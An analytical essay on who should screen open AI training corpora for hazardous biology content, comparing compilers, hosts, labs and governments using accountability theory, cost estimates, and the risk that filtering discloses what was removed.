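The law requires almost no one to search a shared corpus for hazardous content, which leaves open the question of who should. Compilers, hosts, labs and governments could each do part of the screening, but each has a decent reason to leave it to one of the others.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He observed that so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the whole group. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome and acted willingly.

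In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of "many hands" to computers. Many people write a large program, often using components from elsewhere, so after a failure there may be nobody who can answer for the whole. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, applies the argument to machine learning. Nissenbaum had described four barriers to accountability, including many hands and the software industry's habit of claiming ownership of its products while using licence terms to refuse liability for them. Common Crawl's terms also refuse responsibility, but the organisation lets anyone use its data for free, which makes the refusal easier to defend.

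Responsibility is harder to assign when the work is split among different organisations. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) studies companies that sell AI as an online service and build on one another's products. A company usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but little more. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon. It makes risk assessment difficult because the company that builds a model doesn't know how people will use it, and customers don't know how the company built it. Outsiders know little more, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on who supplies whom as relatively underdeveloped.

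The compilers of an open corpus such as FineWeb can't see what most people do with it, but a lab that downloads it can read every page. The lab therefore knows both the data and the model, which is rarely true of anyone in the supply chains that Cobbe and colleagues describe.

### Blame and work

The problem of many hands can mean that nobody is to blame after an attack, or that nobody did the work that might have prevented it. Either can be true without the other. Ten labs could each run a careful filter, and a court could still be unable to decide whose copy of a virology paper had helped the attacker. A law could make one company liable for everything, and that company might still decide that paying damages was cheaper than filtering.

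Much of the writing on AI supply chains concerns blame. *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the conditions under which AI accountability fails into nine categories, including gaps between organisations. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly blame another, but adds that the same confusion makes it hard to tell who can fix the problem.

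The best evidence on how people working on AI see their responsibility for harm comes from *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022), which reports interviews with 27 of them in companies, universities and open-source projects. They consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but thought dealing with it was someone else's job, almost always outside their own team. One compared the work to making machines that make pipe, which a customer then turns into gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." Another had published a machine-translation demonstration and expected whoever deployed it to deal with its biases.

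People closer to the final user also left the work to others. A technical lead at a firm that makes virtual-reality software for defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with customers. One interviewee did no ethics work because nobody had assigned it, and some teams gave their ethics paperwork to contractors.

The sample is small, the researchers recruited it partly through people they knew, and the interviewees mostly built models and software. It is still useful evidence about corpora, because Common Crawl's director gave much the same answer, leaving content classification to the downstream user.

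Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that if no one is responsible for a failure, or everyone is, no one is likely to do anything about it. One remedy is to describe the failure more narrowly. Perhaps nobody is responsible for all the damage from an oil spill, but particular people may be responsible for skipping the usual safety precautions on the well. This helps less with corpora, because screening for hazardous biology has never been a usual precaution for compilers to skip.

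Thompson's main remedy is to appoint overseers in advance and make them responsible for finding and correcting weaknesses in how an organisation works. If they neglect the job, it is clear who is to blame. Thompson criticises the commission on the September 11 attacks for blaming a "failure of imagination" and for reporting that information "was not shared" without naming who should have shared it. A recommendation that "the AI community" should audit its data would also fail to name who is responsible. But Thompson was writing about organisations that a government can redesign, and nobody has the authority to appoint one overseer for Common Crawl, Hugging Face and a lab in Beijing.

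Widder and Nafus suggest that each party could add to a document that accompanies the data or model, which customers could request from their suppliers or require by contract. This would need no central authority. For a corpus, the document might list the hazards the compiler had searched for, with the tool and date of each search, so that a lab could see what remained to be done. They also consider abandoning large general-purpose components in favour of software built with the people who will use it. That would avoid many of these problems, but it is hard to reconcile with training on trillions of tokens.

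### The compiler

A compiler can screen a corpus once for everyone who uses it. If FineWeb's compilers removed a hazardous virology paper, everyone who later downloaded the corpus would get a version without it, including student groups with no safety staff. Compilers already run software over every page, so they could add a hazard filter without needing any new access.

However, many compilers lack the money and staff to screen their data. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors include compilers of the Common Pile and FineWeb, points out that many open projects depend on volunteers and have no legal entity responsible for the result. It adds that a compiler can't prevent every harm by changing the dataset, because people will use it in many different contexts. For example, FineWeb's compilers don't know whether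 the next person to download it will train a chatbot or a model to help vaccine researchers.

Volunteers can credibly say that they cannot afford to screen a corpus, but that excuse is weak for Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy for almost $13 billion. The more serious difficulty is that compilers do not know how their corpora will be used. A compiler could respond by publishing a filtered version as the default and giving the removed text to researchers, such as those working on vaccines, who fill in a request form. Most users would probably accept the default.

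### The host

A host can reach every copy on its own site, including copies that other users have uploaded under different names and that the original compiler may not know about. Baack and colleagues advise compilers to consider how publishing on several platforms affects their ability to keep a dataset up to date. A host could at least find the outdated copies on its own platform.

A hosting platform such as Hugging Face does not choose the content it stores. Asking its moderators to decide which virology papers are too dangerous would make them scientific editors, with little expertise and a strong incentive to remove anything doubtful. The uploader could also move a removed file to another site.

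A host could screen for hazardous content while leaving most of the judgement to specialists. Hugging Face already emails uploaders when it finds a leaked password, and it could run a classifier built by specialists and send uploaders the results privately in the same way. It could also look for exact copies of collections that specialists have restricted access to, such as the WMDP biology papers, without making any judgement about biology. Uploaders could ignore a private warning, so the host would still need a rule for the most serious cases.

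### The lab

The lab makes money from the model, or at least gains reputation, and has the most control over the result. It can adjust the filter to suit the model, measure what the model still knows and decide whether to release it. Cooper and colleagues note that a party may be accountable for a harm without being directly responsible for it, because it is wealthy or can explain what happened. A large lab usually meets both conditions.

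If each lab is responsible for its own filtering, many repeat the same work in secret, and those without the staff to do it may not filter at all.

Some repeated filtering is useful because separate filters make different mistakes, whereas a flaw in one shared filter would affect every model trained on the corpus. A lab with its own crawler or private datasets also needs a filter for those, whatever the compilers do. Labs could also share more of their filtering results. None of this helps with a small lab that trains on an open corpus, filters nothing and publishes the weights. Such labs are the best reason for compilers to do some of the filtering.

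### The state

Governments know things about attackers that no corpus compiler or lab does, and much of that knowledge is classified. A lab's specialists might remove a lot of harmless virology but miss the one technique that a real group was struggling with. Intelligence agencies are more likely to know what that technique is.

Letting governments decide what to remove risks censorship. A government that could order corpus compilers to remove lawful science might later do the same with politics or history, and authors could hardly challenge the list of removals if it were secret. Even a request can be controversial, as when a US government advisory board asked two journals in December 2011 to leave out details of experiments on bird flu. The board recommended publication in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared that year. Removing a paper from a training corpus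 is milder than keeping it out of a journal, since people can still read it, but the difference will shrink as more people learn about science from AI models.

A government could contribute its knowledge without deciding what anyone may publish. It could run a lab's classifier on secret examples and report only how many the classifier caught. It could also test the finished model. In July 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He emphasised that nobody can withdraw weights once they are public. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would benefit from a test that was harder for open models to pass, but the argument is sound regardless. Testing would leave each lab free to choose between filtering and other methods. It would not clean the shared corpus, and small models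 would probably be exempt.

### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should aim to minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. It should therefore place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, even if someone else seems more at fault. This rule suits the problem of many hands because it gives a way to choose between parties without deciding who is most to blame.

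The computing cost of screening can be estimated from Deep Ignorance, whose filter ran on 80 chips for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, for models trained on about 0.55 trillion tokens. Atlantic-CC, the recent corpus curated by language models, has 17.1 trillion tokens, about 31 times as many. If computing time scales in proportion, filtering it would take about 90,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $270,000 to $360,000 at $3 to $4 per chip-hour.

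Someone also has to test whether the filter works. The Deep Ignorance team's pretraining runs were done under a compute contract worth $476,000. The table compares one shared effort with ten labs working separately, on the assumption that each party that builds a filter spends the same amount on testing it.

| Cost | One shared screening | Ten labs separately |
|---|---|---|
| Running the filter on 17.1 trillion tokens | $0.36 million | $3.6 million |
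| Training models to test the filter | $0.48 million | $4.8 million |
| Total | $0.84 million | $8.4 million |

These figures assume that the cost of filtering is proportional to the amount of text and that the blocklist sends the same share of documents to the classifier. A corpus with more biology would cost more to filter. The estimate covers a single pass with a classifier trained on English and leaves out salaries, specialists' fees and the cost of adapting the filter to new languages. A lab that trained on only part of the corpus would pay less, and a compiler who used only the blocklist would not need expensive chips.

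Sharing the work would save about $7.5 million, which is a lot for a non-profit but very little for the industry. If all ten labs filtered the corpus separately, the total cost would be about the same as training gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million chip-hours, or $8.4 million at $4 an hour. The saving would be smaller in practice, since a lab that has already built and tested a filter for its private data can run it on the shared corpus for $360,000 or less. Avoiding duplicated computing is therefore a weak argument for making compilers responsible. A better argument is that shared screening would reach the small labs that would otherwise do nothing.

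Calabresi's test also counts costs of avoiding the harm other than computing. A compiler who removes virology removes it for every user, including those who need it, whereas a lab can remove it from a general chatbot and keep it in a model for approved biologists. A lab that keeps its weights private might avoid much of the danger even more cheaply by screening requests. The compiler can therefore probably run a filter most cheaply, but the lab is better placed to decide what to filter.

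In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Douglas Melamed suggested that when nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is, the cost should fall on whoever can most easily pay the right party to act. Under this rule, the cost should clearly fall on the labs. A lab can find the compilers of a corpus and pay them to screen it, while a compiler can't charge labs it doesn't know about. Baack's proposal that AI builders fund independent intermediaries to filter Common Crawl would work this way. Each lab would remain responsible for its own model, but several could share the cost of one good filter.

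Courts could create a similar incentive. On Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, a review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper notes that the problem of many hands has already led to arguments for strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, and for enterprise liability, which makes a business pay for harm its activities cause. Either would give labs a reason to buy screening. But liability is a weak incentive if victims can't prove that the model made a difference, or if the damage far exceeds what the lab could pay.

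### The disclosure problem

Whoever screens an open corpus risks publishing a guide to what they removed, since anyone can compare the filtered and unfiltered versions. LAION and Deep Ignorance both faced this problem.

The more precise a filter is, the more concentrated hazardous documents are in the pile it removes. If a filter removes a fraction *q* of all documents and a fraction *r* of the hazardous ones, hazardous documents are *r*/*q* times as common in the removed pile as in the original corpus. The strong Deep Ignorance filter removed 8.42% of documents, so even if it caught every hazardous one, they would be only about 12 times as common in the pile. If one document in 10,000 were hazardous in the original corpus, about one in 840 of the removed documents would be. A much more precise filter might remove only two documents in 10,000, one of them hazardous. This would keep nearly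 all harmless biology in the corpus, but half of the removed pile would be hazardous.

A filter that removes less harmless biology is more useful to biologists, but it also makes the hazardous documents easier to pick out from what was removed. LAION chose secrecy when it removed 65 million entries to hide 2,236 illegal links among them, or about one in 29,000 of the entries removed. Removing harmless entries to hide hazardous ones works less well for text.

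The comparison would mainly help novices, who lack the expertise to choose the right papers themselves. Compilers have several ways to reduce the risk.

#### Labels

Baack and colleagues suggest that compilers either remove content that conflicts with their stated values or mark it and let users decide how to handle it. Marking hazardous papers individually would guide attackers to them, but broad subject labels are much safer. The teams behind Olmo 3 and Marin already sort documents by topic, and an attacker would learn nothing from a label such as "virology" that a paper's title doesn't already reveal. A cautious lab could leave out the whole subject, but it would lose a lot of harmless science.

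#### Shared classifiers

A compiler can leave the corpus unfiltered and give labs a tool for filtering it. Microsoft did this for toxic pages when it released HarmFormer, and EleutherAI and its partners published the code for their biology filter. Labs then don't have to develop their own filters, but an attacker could use the same tool to find hazardous text. Searching all of Atlantic-CC this way might cost an attacker $360,000, but searching only its biology pages would be far cheaper. Giving the tool only to labs that identify themselves would help, but if many labs have it, it will probably leak eventually.

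#### Gated originals

A compiler could publish the filtered corpus openly and restrict access to the original, as Li and colleagues did with the WMDP biology papers. Baack and colleagues agree that not every dataset needs to be open to everyone, though the restrictions they describe were meant to protect the people whose data was in the datasets.

Gating is a weak control for web text because Common Crawl's archive is public. Baack and colleagues urge compilers to publish the code and reasoning for every filtering step so that others can reproduce the dataset, but anyone who followed those instructions and skipped the hazard filter could rebuild the unfiltered version. A compiler would have to keep at least that step secret, and even then someone could compare the published dataset with the raw crawl to see what was removed. Gating is much more useful for new material that has never been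 on the open web, which is why the Biosecurity Data Levels apply only to new data.

#### Confidential audits

An outside team could search the corpus, publish only how much hazardous content it found, and privately give the compiler the list of documents. Thiel's team, Truffle Security and OpenAI have each tried parts of this, but none searched a shared text corpus for hazardous biology.

The main difficulty is measuring what the auditors missed, which makes it much harder to show that a corpus is clean than to show that it has a problem. If one document in 10,000 is hazardous, specialists would have to read a million random documents to find about a hundred hazardous ones, so they would use a classifier and read mostly what it flagged. If they also read 1,000 random unflagged documents and found nothing hazardous, they could be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that fewer than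 about 3 in 1,000 of the unflagged documents were hazardous. In a corpus the size of the one used for Deep Ignorance, that could still be more than a million hazardous documents.

The compiler would also have to act on the list without revealing it. The best time for an audit is therefore probably before a corpus's first release, although the raw crawl would still be public.

#### Legal protection

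In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a safe harbour for people who test AI models in good faith, under which companies would promise not to sue them or close their accounts. People who audit open corpora need this less, since they can already read the text legally. They would mainly need protection when handling a list of the most dangerous documents, because a prosecutor might view such a list with suspicion.

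Compilers may need protection more than auditors do. A compiler who commissions an audit and is slow to act on it has created evidence for a lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer has reason to advise against looking for hazardous text and to rely on the defence that nobody knew it was there. Baack and colleagues propose a safe harbour that would give dataset builders time to correct licensing errors before facing legal consequences. Lawmakers could extend it to compilers who search for hazards and deal promptly with what they find. Europe's Digital Services Act already protects hosts that search voluntarily, but that protection does not cover compilers.
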